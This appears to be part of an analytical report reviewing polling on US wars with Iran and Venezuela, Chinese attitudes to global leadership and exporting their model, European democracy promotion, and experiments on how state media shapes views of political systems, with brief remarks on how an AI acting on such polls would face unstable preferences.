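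Presidents often gain support at the start of a war, a pattern political scientists call the rally-round-the-flag effect. In *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*, Ramsay and Gallagher (2026) reviewed the public polls from the first two months of the war and found no rally that brought support to a majority. Support was highest in the first days, when a Fox News poll found an even split. Quinnipiac found that 40 percent of registered voters were in support in early March and 30 percent in July. In Iraq, by contrast, majorities backed the war for its first two years.

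News reports often blamed the war's unpopularity on fuel prices, which rose after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route for much of the region's oil. Ramsay and Gallagher argue that fuel prices explain too little, because most people had doubts almost from the beginning. In CNN's poll from the first two days, 56 percent expected a long conflict. A week into the war, 59 percent told Quinnipiac that Iran had not posed an imminent military threat. By mid-March, two-thirds wanted to end American involvement quickly, even if the country did not achieve all its goals.

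With Iran, too, Americans cared more about threats than about the country's form of government. AP-NORC's *Most say the United States' recent military actions against Iran have gone* (2026) reports that 65 percent thought it extremely or very important to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Only 33 percent said the same about replacing its government with one "friendlier to U.S. interests", which could include a dictatorship. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2026) notes that Americans generally oppose using troops to force a change of leadership, although 71 percent would use them to stop a country from supporting a terrorist group.

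Many Americans wanted a different Iranian government. In YouGov's first wartime poll, 42 percent thought the United States would be better off with someone other than Khamenei in power, and 3 percent preferred him. But many also doubted that the war would help Iranians. In a late-March Reuters/Ipsos poll, 49 percent expected the military action to make life in Iran worse over the next year, and 21 percent expected it to make life better. Some opponents of the war therefore probably objected on practical grounds.

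### Following party leaders

Republicans changed their minds quickly about Venezuela. According to Axios' *In dramatic shift, Republicans embrace Trump's Venezuela mission* (2026), about three in ten supported military action there in the autumn of 2025. Support for invading rose from 43 percent in late December to nearly three-quarters just after Maduro's capture. Support for overthrowing him rose by 34 points among Republicans and 18 points nationally. Republicans make up about a third of YouGov's samples, so they account for roughly 11 of those 18 points. The other 7 came from Democrats and independents, who had little reason to follow Trump.

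The raid's success can't explain all of the change among Republicans. In December, 58 percent of them said Trump should seek authorisation from Congress before using force in Venezuela. In mid-January, only 21 percent said he should have. A successful raid may show that a plan was sound, but it has no obvious bearing on whether a president needs permission. Democrats had seen the same success, yet the share of them who wanted the country to take an active part in world affairs fell from 58 to 47 percent in two weeks, while the share of Republicans who did rose from 45 to 55 percent.

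Even beliefs about whether interventions work became more partisan. In December, 37 percent of Republicans thought American military interventions usually improve the countries where they occur. In the first days of the Iran war, 57 percent did, compared with 9 percent of Democrats.

Pew's questions about the three interventions show how far apart the parties have moved. The 2026 figures include independents who lean towards each party.

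| Support for the use of force | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, March 2003 | 93 | 59 |
| Removing Maduro, January 2026 | 69 | 14 |
| Iran, March 2026 | 71 | 11 |

The Iraq figures come from Pew Research Center, and the Iran figures come from *Americans Broadly Disapprove of U.S. Military Action in Iran* (Shepard and Daniller, 2026). Republican presidents ordered all three operations. In 2002, however, Congress voted overwhelmingly to authorise force against Iraq, with support from prominent Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, so Democratic voters heard leaders of their own party support the war. That may be why so many of them backed it, though memories of September 11 must have contributed.

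Partisans don't always follow their leaders. Republicans were evenly divided on whether the United States should run Venezuela, and 74 percent said Venezuelans should decide their country's future leadership, close to the 83 percent of Democrats who said so. Shepard and Daniller found that 79 percent of people who called themselves Republicans approved of Trump's handling of Iran, but only 52 percent of independents who leaned Republican did.

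### Why this makes a stable preference hard to find

Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 percent of the public adopts one party leader's position on an intervention and another 30 percent adopts the other party leader's. The remaining 40 percent have settled views, with 15 percent of the public in favour and 25 percent against. Support is then 75 percent if both leaders want the intervention, 45 percent if only one does, and 15 percent if neither does. An AI that acted on polls of this public would mostly be carrying out the leaders' wishes, and its instructions could reverse after an election even if nobody's values had changed.

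An AI acting for Republican voters would also have to decide when to measure their opinion. Fewer than half wanted to overthrow Maduro in December, but 78 percent were in favour in mid-January. Support rose partly because the failure some had feared did not happen, and partly out of loyalty to a president who had already acted. If the AI counted approval after the fact as permission, a leader could obtain permission for an intervention by carrying it out first.

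One could try to correct for this by keeping people's values and replacing their estimates of cost and success with better ones. For Iraq, that would have reversed the result, since most Americans said they would not support the war if Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. But a poll answer of "support" combines people's values, their estimates and their trust in the president, so it can't show how much each contributed. All three may have changed among Republicans in January 2026.

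The raid on Caracas comes closest of these cases to an intervention that requires little sacrifice and is sure to work, yet 45 percent of Americans still opposed overthrowing Maduro after the raid had succeeded. Some of that opposition may have been principled, but some probably came from distrust of Trump and might disappear if a president the opponents trusted did the same thing.

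## What Chinese citizens say about their country's role abroad

Most Chinese citizens want their country to be powerful in the world, but only about a third say it should export its political and economic model. Pollsters seldom ask people in China about exporting the model and mostly ask about leadership, territory and security. The results are often hard to compare with those from the United States, where pollsters ask whether the country should promote democracy.

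### Leadership and national greatness

Between April and June 2025, interviewers telephoned 1,002 adults in mainland China for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center. Ninety percent thought it best for China to take an active part in world affairs (Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*). In *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, Smeltz and Dong compare the Chinese answers with those Americans gave when the Chicago Council asked them the same questions. The table gives percentages.

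| Answer | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Our country should take an active part in world affairs | 90 | 60 |
| Our country is the greatest in the world | 69 | 53 |
| Our country should share world leadership | 48 | 66 |
| Our country should be the dominant world leader | 41 | 22 |
| Our country should have no leadership role | 11 | 12 |

The Council last asked Americans about leadership in 2023, so their views may have changed since President Trump returned to office. The other American answers are from July 2025. In 2023, 36 percent of Republicans and 16 percent of Democrats wanted the United States to dominate. Chinese citizens overall were only slightly more likely than Republicans to want their own country to dominate.

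Americans answered the survey online, while Chinese respondents spoke to a live interviewer, and people may give more agreeable answers to an interviewer than they do online. This could explain part of the 30-point gap in support for an active role abroad, but probably not most of it. Even among Chinese adults who had not finished high school, the group least interested in world affairs, 75 percent wanted an active role.

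Americans were once about as likely to call their country the greatest as Chinese people are today, with 70 percent doing so in 2012. The gap between the two countries is now widest among young adults. About six in ten Chinese under 30 call their country the greatest, compared with 39 percent of Americans of that age.

Some people who want China to dominate mean something fairly mild by it. In the same telephone survey, 77 percent agreed that China should be more willing to make decisions within the United Nations, even if it sometimes has to compromise, so at least 18 percent of the sample must have wanted China to dominate and also agreed with this. For them, dominance may mostly mean high rank. In The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026), Nick Zeller of the Carter Center says the Chinese public believes it lives in a "G2 world", with only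 China and the United States in the top group.

### Exporting the Chinese model

One survey asks directly whether China should spread its system. For *How China Sees the World in 2024* (Hasmath, 2024), a Chinese polling firm asked people in early 2024 how far they agreed with a series of statements, on a scale from one to seven. The table shows the four statements in favor of extending China's influence, with a score of four counted as neutral. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

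| Statement | Agree (%) | Neutral (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China should increase its global military presence to improve its security | 68 | 20 | 12 |
| The more a nation cooperates with China, the better off it will be | 58 | 23 | 20 |
| China should change international practices and laws to reflect Chinese norms and values | 46 | 30 | 24 |
| China's political and economic model should be exported to other nations | 32 | 30 | 36 |

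Support is highest for protecting China and lowest for changing how other countries run themselves. Communist Party members supported exporting China's model slightly more than other people did, but their average score of 3.94 was still just below neutral. The whole sample averaged about 3.8.

Even the 32 percent did not necessarily want to impose China's model on other countries. "Exported" could mean offering the model to countries that ask for it, and the statement did not specify whether the other nations would agree. It also combined politics with economics, so a respondent might want African governments to copy China's industrial policy but have no opinion about whether they hold elections.

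These answers look very different from American ones. In 2025, 73 percent of Americans told Gallup that helping other countries build democracies was at least somewhat important. But democracy is a value many countries share, while "China's political and economic model" belongs to one country. Americans might be less enthusiastic if asked about exporting the American political and economic model.

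#### Dominance without conversion

A country can dominate others without converting them to its values, as the United States did when it helped bring down elected governments during the Cold War. It can also spread its values by example alone.

The 41 percent who want China to be dominant may want it to win disputes over trade, islands and Taiwan without caring how countries such as Brazil choose their leaders. If so, an AI acting for them would have a reason to weaken any government that opposed China in these disputes, democratic or not, but no reason to replace a democracy that cooperated.

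### Force, allies and foreign governments

Answers to questions about particular countries also suggest that the public cares about China's interests and about order near its borders. *Sovereignty, Security, & U.S.-China Relations* (Zeller, Sexton and colleagues, 2025) reports a September 2024 survey of 2,465 Chinese internet users aged 18 to 54, conducted for the Carter Center and Emory University. Of the respondents, 72.2 percent would send Chinese peacekeepers to Myanmar, where China had helped broker a ceasefire between the military government and ethnic armed groups, and only 4.4 percent disagreed. A smaller majority, 52.5 percent, thought the Taliban should be recognised as Afghanistan's rightful government, and 66.1 percent agreed that supporting Russia's operation in Ukraine remained in China's national interest.

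None of these policies would make another country more like China. The peacekeepers would enforce a ceasefire and leave Myanmar's generals in office. Recognising the Taliban means dealing with whoever holds power in Kabul. But the researchers gave respondents little opportunity to show concern about how other people are governed. They did not ask, for example, whether Myanmar should hold elections or whether recognition should depend on the Taliban letting girls go to school. Their question about Russia was about China's interest, so respondents could agree even if they thought the invasion was wrong.

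Respondents were much less flexible about territory. In Zeller and colleagues' survey, 81.1 percent agreed that the Philippines and Vietnam should respect China's sovereignty over the South China Sea "regardless of what international law says". On the Indian border, 79.7 percent chose holding on to China's claims, even at the risk of conflict, over negotiating a compromise.

#### China Pulse

In March 2026, the Carter Center and Emory University published the first results of China Pulse, a survey they plan to repeat twice a year. They surveyed 2,506 adults between late October 2025 and 1 January 2026. *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* describes a public that is willing to accept economic losses to support friendly countries but reluctant to fight for them. Fifty-nine percent would strengthen economic cooperation with Russia even if China suffered sanctions as a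 result. Only 28 percent would send troops to help Russia, and 44 percent opposed doing so.

Some respondents would give up a territorial claim for security. If the Philippines ended its defence treaty with the United States, 43 percent would back down from China's claim to Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea, and 37 percent would not. Only 38 percent would do so in exchange for Philippine support over Taiwan.

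Political systems don't explain which neighbours Chinese people like. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents gave Taiwan 62, Russia 56, Singapore 50, Vietnam 30 and Japan 21. Vietnam is a one-party communist state like China, yet its score was less than half that of democratic Taiwan. Taiwan is a special case, because Chinese people are taught that it is part of their country. The Carter Center and Emory University think close ties to the United States explain most of the low scores, along with border disputes and, for Japan, memories of its wartime violence.

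Political values are also a small part of how Chinese people see their rivalry with the United States. In the Carter Center and Emory University's *Threat and Opportunity*, 73 percent of respondents call the United States a threat to China's security. Of those, 83 percent name Taiwan as a reason and 80 percent name trade and economics. Only 31 percent name American political values such as democracy and human rights, which amounts to less than a quarter of everyone surveyed.

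Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy found something similar in its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2024). Over 40 percent of respondents believed the United States was attempting "peaceful evolution", the Communist Party's term for changing China's political system gradually through outside influence. But only 7 percent chose democracy and human rights as the most serious American challenge to China's internal stability.

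### Foreign aid

In an April 2024 survey by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, 55.6 percent of Chinese respondents said their country's foreign aid was excessive. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* (2025) quotes this result as 45 percent, but Tsinghua's own report gives 55.6 percent.

A year later, respondents were much more favorable to foreign aid. In the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), 27 percent wanted to reduce aid, 38 percent to keep it the same and 35 percent to increase it. Some of the change may be due to the neutral and "don't know" options that the researchers added to some questions in 2025. Military bases were much more popular than aid, with 76 percent saying China could set them up overseas when necessary, even if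 this meant greater losses of people and property.

Chinese state media usually defend foreign aid by saying it benefits China. In *Authoritarian Propaganda and Domestic Support for Foreign Aid*, Shen and Huang (2026) studied 80 years of articles in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Under Mao Zedong, the newspaper presented aid as solidarity with other peoples in a shared struggle against imperialism. It later published more about infrastructure, farming and medicine, and about China's standing in the world.

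Shen and Huang also showed passages based on the newspaper to some of their 2,954 online respondents. Support for aid rose when people read that it helped China's economy, helped China compete with other powers or won praise from foreigners. A passage about humanitarian responsibility had a weaker effect, which was not consistently significant. These results suggest that arguments about national benefit are more persuasive. They don't show that respondents were indifferent to foreigners in need, because most already supported aid.

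### Belief in the official ideology

Surveys by Chinese researchers suggest that much of the public barely knows socialist ideology, and people are unlikely to want to spread an ideology they barely know. The Government of Canada's *Changing ideological influence in China* reviews several of these surveys. They are small and local, and the ones with dates are from 2015 and 2016, so they describe the early years of President Xi Jinping's campaign to revive socialist belief.

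Officials were the most committed. Almost 80 percent of 1,300 officials in Anhui province chose Marxism as their belief system. But about 65 percent of respondents to 150 questionnaires in six villages had never heard of the local Marxist study sessions. At four universities in Hunan province, 96 percent of students could not accurately describe the "Four Comprehensives", one of Xi's main political slogans, and 35 percent said they wanted to nap during political classes.

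Many people nevertheless agreed with the ideology in general terms. In a survey of 200 students in the city of Hefei, 68 percent said Marxism should be China's mainstream ideology and 38 percent said China could try Western democracy and a multi-party system, so at least 6 percent said both. The Government of Canada concludes that most supporters who are not officials are pragmatic, and that many only pretend to believe to help their careers.

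A Chinese citizen can be bored by Marxism and still be proud of how China is run. She might credit the government with fast trains, safe streets and rising incomes, and think poorer countries would do well to copy it. If she wanted China to export anything, it would be these results, so an AI acting for her might build railways abroad without setting up Communist Party cells.

### Non-interference in principle and in practice

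China's official position is that no country should interfere in another's internal affairs. In 1954, China and India wrote this into a treaty as one of the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, and Premier Zhou Enlai promoted the principles at a conference of Asian and African countries the following year. The position grew out of China's experience from the 1840s onward, when foreign powers forced it to open its ports, took some of its territory and claimed the right to try their own citizens in their own courts on Chinese soil.

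International law has a similar but narrower rule. Interference is unlawful if it coerces another state over something that state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system. Persuasion and criticism are allowed. Chinese officials often leave out the requirement of coercion. In 2022, when Britain announced that it would make it easier for more Hong Kong residents to live and work in the UK, the Chinese embassy called this gross interference and a serious breach of international law.

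The Chinese government makes similar promises about its own conduct. It has pledged not to interfere in how African countries choose to develop, impose its will on them or attach political conditions to aid. Taken literally, these pledges commit it to tolerating other countries' choices.

But the policy protects governments, which may not represent their people. In the 1990s, China described the genocide in Rwanda and the ethnic cleansing in Srebrenica as domestic affairs. Respecting people's right to their own values is no reason to tolerate a government that is killing them.

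#### Selective use

Whether China objects to interference depends on who is interfering and what is at stake. It has accepted World Trade Organization rulings that dealt with its censorship system, but it has rejected recommendations about censorship from a United Nations review of its human rights record. The trade rulings are binding and concern different aspects of censorship, but both cases involve outsiders telling China what to do about its own media.

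China has also put pressure on other countries over their own affairs. In 2010, the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese writer. The Chinese government called the award interference in its "judicial sovereignty" and placed new controls on Norwegian salmon. The salmon's share of the Chinese market fell from over 80 percent to 25 percent. On Ukraine, Chinese officials say they respect every country's sovereignty but add that others must respect "legitimate security concerns", which in practice means Russia's.

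The salmon dispute shows how a dominant China might limit other societies without exporting its system. China punished Norway because a committee there had honoured a critic of the Chinese government, but it did not ask Norway to give up democracy. If an AI enforced that kind of deference everywhere, foreigners could keep their parliaments and religions but would lose some of their freedom to speak about China.

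Inconsistency of this kind is common among powerful states, including the United States, and doesn't prove that the Chinese government is insincere. But it raises the question of whether the policy would survive a large increase in China's power, since a weak country has more to gain from a rule against interference than a strong one. Some Chinese scholars already argue for changing the policy. Yang Zewei, a law professor at Wuhan University, argues that it no longer suits China's international standing and proposes a doctrine of "protective intervention" for humanitarian disasters and serious threats to China's interests. This practical argument for giving up non-interference becomes stronger as intervention becomes easier.

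### How reliable the answers are

Chinese citizens have reasons to be careful when a stranger asks about politics. Smeltz and colleagues list self-censorship as one of the difficulties of polling in China, and they asked only about foreign policy to avoid more sensitive domestic subjects. They also note that other organisations have repeatedly found similar patterns of opinion.

Self-censorship could raise some figures and lower others. The government wants China to play a larger role in the world, so a cautious person would say she wants this too, which would raise the 90 percent figure. The government also says it doesn't impose its will on others, so the same person might say no to exporting China's model. True support for exporting it could therefore be higher than 32 percent.

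Respondents sometimes disagree with the official position. Over half of those in the 2024 Tsinghua survey said the government was giving too much aid, and 43 percent of those in China Pulse would give up a territorial claim under certain conditions. *Public Opinion in China*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes research by Pan and Xu, who found a surprising breadth of views on politics, the economy and nationalism. The range would probably be narrower if everyone were simply repeating official positions. Pan and Xu also found that many Chinese people are very patriotic but very few support war for patriotic goals.

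#### Who takes part

Online surveys tend to miss people who are older or less educated. Three-quarters of the respondents in Tsinghua's 2024 survey had a bachelor's degree or a vocational college qualification, and only 3 percent had no schooling beyond middle school. Zeller and colleagues left out everyone over 54.

Online surveys are likely to make the Chinese public look more cooperative than it is, because the groups they miss have different opinions. In the telephone survey, older people were more likely than younger ones to want China to dominate, and 35 percent of those with a college degree wanted it, compared with 41 percent overall. In the Tsinghua survey, 59 percent of people with the least education wanted China to settle disagreements with other countries by relying on its own strength, compared with 38 percent of those with postgraduate degrees.

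#### Answers that don't fit together

Some results are too far apart to reflect settled opinion. In April 2024, about 60 percent of Tsinghua's respondents agreed that domestic affairs should take precedence over foreign policy, and under 9 percent disagreed. In Hasmath's survey a few weeks or months earlier, about a quarter agreed that China should concentrate more on domestic affairs than on global matters, and roughly 45 percent disagreed. The wording and samples differed, but the two statements mean nearly the same thing.

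People can also contradict themselves within a single survey. In a September 2024 survey by Zeller and colleagues, 55.1 percent agreed that China should not use force over Taiwan "under any circumstances". The researchers then asked how long China should wait before using force, and only 18.1 percent said no military action was needed. At least 37 percent must have rejected force entirely and then chosen a deadline for it. The wording of the second question implied that China would eventually use force, and many people seem to have accepted that. China Pulse has since found more evidence of mixed feelings, and the Carter Center and Emory University's *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* concludes that there is no public mandate for an invasion.

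Opinion can also appear to change quickly. In 2024, 42 percent of Tsinghua's respondents mainly blamed third parties, rather than Russia or Ukraine, for the war in Ukraine. In 2025 only 4 percent did, and the share blaming both Russia and Ukraine had doubled to 70 percent. Either the two surveys are not really comparable or many people had no firm view.

#### State-run polls

Polls by state media warrant more caution. *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, surveys Chinese citizens every year. Atqnews' *Survey Shows Strong Public Support in China* reports that over 90 percent of respondents expected China to help shape a fairer global order. Few people would object to fairness, so this is weak evidence of what kind of order they want or what they would do to countries that preferred another one.

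The newspaper's research institute also polls foreigners. According to the China Media Project, the institute claims to have surveyed about 51,700 people in 46 countries in 2025 about concepts from "Xi Jinping Thought", the president's official doctrine. State media then promoted the results throughout China. Chinese readers who see reports that foreigners admire their country's ideas may come to think that exporting those ideas would be welcome, and may answer other pollsters accordingly.

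#### Measuring hidden opinion

Researchers can use a list experiment to study opinions that people may be afraid to admit. They give half the respondents a list of three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "China should export its political system". Nobody has to reveal which statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.0 (invented figures), then about 40 percent agree with the sensitive one.

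Hasmath, the Carter Center and Tsinghua all asked respondents directly. A list experiment on exporting the Chinese model could show whether the 32 percent figure is too low because people followed the official line on non-interference, or too high because agreeing seemed patriotic. The question would also need to specify whether the other country wanted the model.

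## Opinion in other countries, as senders and as receivers

*Transatlantic Trends 2005* found that 74 percent of Europeans said the European Union should help establish democracy in other countries, while 51 percent of Americans said the United States should. The survey was conducted in June 2005 by the German Marshall Fund, an American organisation that promotes cooperation with Europe. Support was lower in the United States even though President Bush had just made democracy promotion the centrepiece of his foreign policy.

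Whether spreading a system means imposing it depends on what the people who would live under it want. Researchers have asked people around the world what kind of country they would choose and what they think of the American and Chinese models. The answers are useful, but they don't show that anyone would agree to let a foreign power install the system they prefer.

### European support and its limits

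The German Marshall Fund surveyed about 1,000 people in each country. The 2005 European figures below cover nine EU members. By 2007 the survey had added Bulgaria and Romania, and the figures on Afghanistan also include Turkey. The later results are from *Transatlantic Trends 2007* (2007).

| Answer | Year | Europeans (%) | Americans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU (or the US) should help establish democracy in other countries | 2005 | 74 | 51 |
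| The EU (or the US) should help establish democracy in other countries | 2007 | 71 | 37 |
| Monitor elections to promote democracy | 2005 | 83 | 68 |
| Send military forces to promote democracy | 2005 | 32 | 39 |
| Limit economic relations with China over human rights violations | 2005 | 54 | 52 |
| Contribute troops to rebuilding Afghanistan | 2007 | 64 | 64 |
| Contribute troops to fight the Taliban | 2007 | 30 | 68 |

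Europeans supported democracy promotion more than Americans did but were less willing to use force for it. At least 42 percent wanted the EU to help establish democracies but did not support sending troops to do it. They made the same distinction in Afghanistan, where twice as many supported sending soldiers to rebuild the country as to fight.

European support may have been higher partly because the two publics were thinking of different policies. The EU had recently admitted several formerly communist countries, which had applied to join and had to become stable democracies first. Americans were watching the war in Iraq. Between 2005 and 2007, support for democracy promotion fell from 76 to 53 percent among Republicans and from 43 to 31 percent among Democrats, but it hardly changed in Europe. If Europeans had the EU's expansion in mind, many of them were approving of help for countries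 that had asked for it rather than of imposing democracy on others.

European support also fell when the policy had an economic cost. Fifty-four percent would limit economic relations with China, 20 points below the share who endorsed promoting democracy in general. In 2007, 31 percent thought the best way to secure energy supplies was to cooperate more with producing countries even if their governments were undemocratic, and half of respondents in Romania agreed. These limits on support are practical, so an AI that made energy cheap at home would remove some of them.

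Faust and Garcia (2014), in *With or Without Force?*, used survey data from 11 EU countries to study who supports democracy promotion. People with more education and working skills were more likely to support it in general but less likely to support military means. People with extreme political views on either side were less likely to support it in general, but those on the extreme right were more likely to support doing it by force. Their support for force probably reflects their attitude toward using the military more than enthusiasm for democracy. Most Europeans opposed military means, though support varied so much between countries that Faust and Garcia question whether Europeans share one outlook on the subject.

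### Germany, Australia and the middle powers today

More recent polls suggest that promoting democracy is rarely the first thing people think of. For *Meinungen zur Außenpolitik 2025* (2025), an annual foreign policy survey by the German foundation Körber-Stiftung, interviewers asked 1,503 German voters in September 2025 to name up to three of the biggest challenges for their country's foreign policy. Only 1 percent mentioned strengthening democracy or human rights, compared with 45 percent who mentioned Ukraine. Respondents had to think of the answers themselves, and many probably named whatever was in the news, so the 1 percent can't be compared with the large majorities who agree when a pollster reads out a statement about democracy.

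The same voters were divided on whether Germany should do more in international crises (48 percent) or hold back (43 percent). Of those who wanted Germany to do more, 72 percent preferred diplomacy and 17 percent military means. Eighty percent of Green voters wanted Germany to do more, compared with 10 percent of voters for the far-right AfD.

In 2020, 60 percent of Australians said that their country's democratic values matter more than its economic interests when the two clash in foreign policy, while more than a third chose economic interests, as Kassam reports in *Australia's foreign policy, global cooperation and values* for the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank. An Australian could choose democratic values because they oppose selling weapons to a dictator, without wanting Australia to try to replace him. The Lowy Institute poll for 2026 has sections on foreign aid and on democracy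 as a domestic issue, but none on promoting democracy abroad.

For *Emerging Middle Powers 2026* (2026), the Körber-Stiftung asked foreign policy experts in four large developing countries and Germany to name priorities. The share who named human rights, equality or democracy was 11 percent in South Africa, 4 percent in Brazil, 3 percent in Germany, 2 percent in Indonesia and 1 percent in India. Ordinary citizens may see things differently, and some experts who gave these answers may have wanted to protect democracy at home rather than spread it.

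### What kind of country people would choose

Most people in most countries tell pollsters they want democracy, but they don't have to give up anything to say so. A conjoint experiment can show how much they want it compared with other good things. Between December 2022 and May 2023, researchers showed 35,281 people in 32 countries, half of them authoritarian, five pairs of imaginary countries and asked which of each pair they would rather live in. The imaginary countries differed at random in whether they had free elections, free speech, limits on the leader's power, a prosperous economy, a crime problem, equal pay for men and women, and ethnic diversity.

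Free and fair elections made people 16 percentage points more likely to choose a country, and prosperity made them 15 points more likely. Respondents always picked one country from each pair, so they chose a country with free elections about 58 percent of the time and one without them about 42 percent. Free speech mattered slightly less than prosperity, and limits on the leader's power mattered much less. Adding any two of the three democratic features typically raised a country's appeal by 25 points, more than prosperity did.

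People under authoritarian governments did not put prosperity and safety further ahead of democracy than people in newer democracies did, although they cared less about free speech. Only citizens of the oldest democracies in the study, the United States, Britain and Australia, responded more strongly to the democratic features, by about 10 points.

The researchers recruited respondents through ads on Facebook and Instagram, mostly in countries where English or Spanish is widely understood. This left out China, where Facebook is blocked, and in some countries the samples had too many educated and politically interested people. The results were similar across the main demographic groups, so this imbalance probably didn't create the preference for elections.

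Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025), in *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, ran a similar experiment in six countries, including Egypt, India, Japan and the United States. They also varied how well off the respondent would personally be. People generally preferred a country with free elections to one without, even if it meant less wealth, worse health care or more corruption. The exception was safety, where respondents tended to prefer a "very safe" country without democratic elections to a "very dangerous" one with them.

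In the 32-country experiment, by contrast, crime had no significant effect on people's choices. This may be because the threats differed in severity. Those researchers described crime as a lasting social problem, which people in high-crime countries may be used to, while "very dangerous" suggests a threat to one's own life. If so, the wish for elections is weakest where violence is worst, and a foreign intervention can itself cause that violence. An Iraqi in 2006 might have gained elections but lost the ability to walk safely to the market. Chu and colleagues' evidence suggests that many people would refuse that trade.

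These preferences also don't match any existing country's whole system. American democracy gives courts and legislatures a lot of power to restrain the president, but people in the 32 countries valued such limits least of the three democratic features. A foreign power that installed the full American system would give them some things they strongly want and others they care much less about.

### Chinese and American messages

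A few minutes of video can change people's views of foreign political models. Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 6,276 people in 19 countries, including Argentina, Britain, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, and published the results in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025). A team member describes the design in *China's Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally* (The Diplomat, 2024).

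The researchers first analysed over 20,000 items from the two governments' foreign media to find videos typical of each side's broadcasts. The Chinese videos covered rising incomes, new infrastructure and officials responding to what citizens wanted. They were clearly labelled and factually accurate, but slanted. The American political videos praised civil liberties and diversity, and the economic ones promoted entrepreneurship.

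The researchers then randomly assigned people to watch two Chinese videos, two American videos, one of each, or two nature videos. Afterwards, respondents said whether they preferred the Chinese or the American model. According to the news site Domino Theory, they were asked which model they would want in their own country and answered on a six-point scale. The table shows the percentage who preferred the Chinese model.

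| Videos watched | Chinese political model (%) | Chinese economic model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nature (the control group) | 16 | 30 |
| One Chinese and one American | 32 | 40 |
| Two Chinese | 54 | 58 |

The six-point scale had no middle answer, so everyone in the control group favored one country's political model: 84 percent preferred the American model and 16 percent preferred China's. Chinese videos more than tripled the share who preferred China's.

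People's opinions changed less than the percentages did. *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* reports that the average respondent went from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. Suppose 1 on the scale means a strong preference for the American model and 6 a strong preference for the Chinese one. Someone who moves from 3 to 4 has moved only one step but now counts as preferring the Chinese model. If many people start at 3, a small shift in opinion is enough to reverse a large majority.

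*Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco, 2023) found that the American videos raised support for the American political model by only 8 points, much less than the Chinese videos raised support for China's. But the American videos had fewer people to win over, because only 16 percent of the control group preferred the Chinese model. They won over about half of the people available to them (8 of 16 points), and the Chinese videos won over about 45 percent (38 of 84). The group that watched one of each is better evidence that the Chinese videos were more persuasive, because its members leaned more toward China than the control group did, although 68 percent of them still preferred the American political model.

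Chinese messages worked best in Africa and Latin America. The Diplomat reports that people in Australia, Britain, Canada and Spain also preferred the Chinese models after watching videos from both sides. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 32 percent for the whole sample, or with Mazzocco's report that Europeans and North Americans were far less likely to favour China even after watching Chinese videos.

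Many respondents misunderstood the Chinese model. In the control group, 43 percent believed that China has a democratic political system, 48 percent that its citizens have a right to free speech, and 25 percent that all adults vote for the national leader. Someone who holds all three beliefs and says she would like the Chinese model in her own country is asking for a political system that China doesn't have.

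#### Outside the experiment

The respondents answered soon after watching videos that researchers had chosen for them, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts or whether people would watch such videos by choice. *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026) cites earlier research on CGTN, China's international broadcaster, which found that the people it persuades most are the least likely to choose to watch it.

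Incerti and colleagues also built a copy of the TikTok app and recruited over 8,500 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some had to watch every video, but most could skip videos, as on the real app. The researchers added real videos from Chinese state media to some people's feeds and videos from independent pro-China influencers to others'. The influencers' videos improved opinions of China, including its political system, especially when they showed how advanced its economy is. The state media videos made opinions worse. The 19-country study did not include Americans, so the two findings on state media can both be right. Together they suggest that a foreign system's appeal depends heavily on the audience and the messenger.

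### How the world sees American and Chinese conduct

Liking a country's system is also different from liking how that country behaves. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries, conducted between February and May 2026. In most of these countries, more people had a favourable view of China than of the United States. The United States was ahead in only six, including India, Japan and South Korea. In Canada, favourable views of the United States fell from 57 percent in 2023 to 33 percent in 2026, while those of China rose from 14 to 44 percent.

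People still tend to think that the American government respects its citizens' freedoms more than the Chinese government does, but the gap has been closing, mainly because the American ratings have fallen sharply. In Sweden, the share who say the American government respects personal freedoms fell from 61 percent in 2021 to 27 percent in 2026. In Mexico, more people now say this of China (35 percent) than of the United States (20 percent).

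Pew also asked people in 17 middle-income countries how much the United States and China interfere in other countries' affairs. In the median country, 75 percent said that the United States interferes a great deal or a fair amount, and 45 percent said the same of China. American forces had seized Venezuela's president a month before the interviews began, but this probably explains little of the result, because the share who said the United States interferes had not changed significantly since 2023 in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico.

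People can say that a country interferes without objecting to it. In Colombia, 75 percent said the United States interferes, yet roughly half or more called it a reliable partner, so at least about a quarter must have said both. Some of them may welcome American pressure on Venezuela or on drug gangs. Others may think that a country can interfere and still be a reliable partner.

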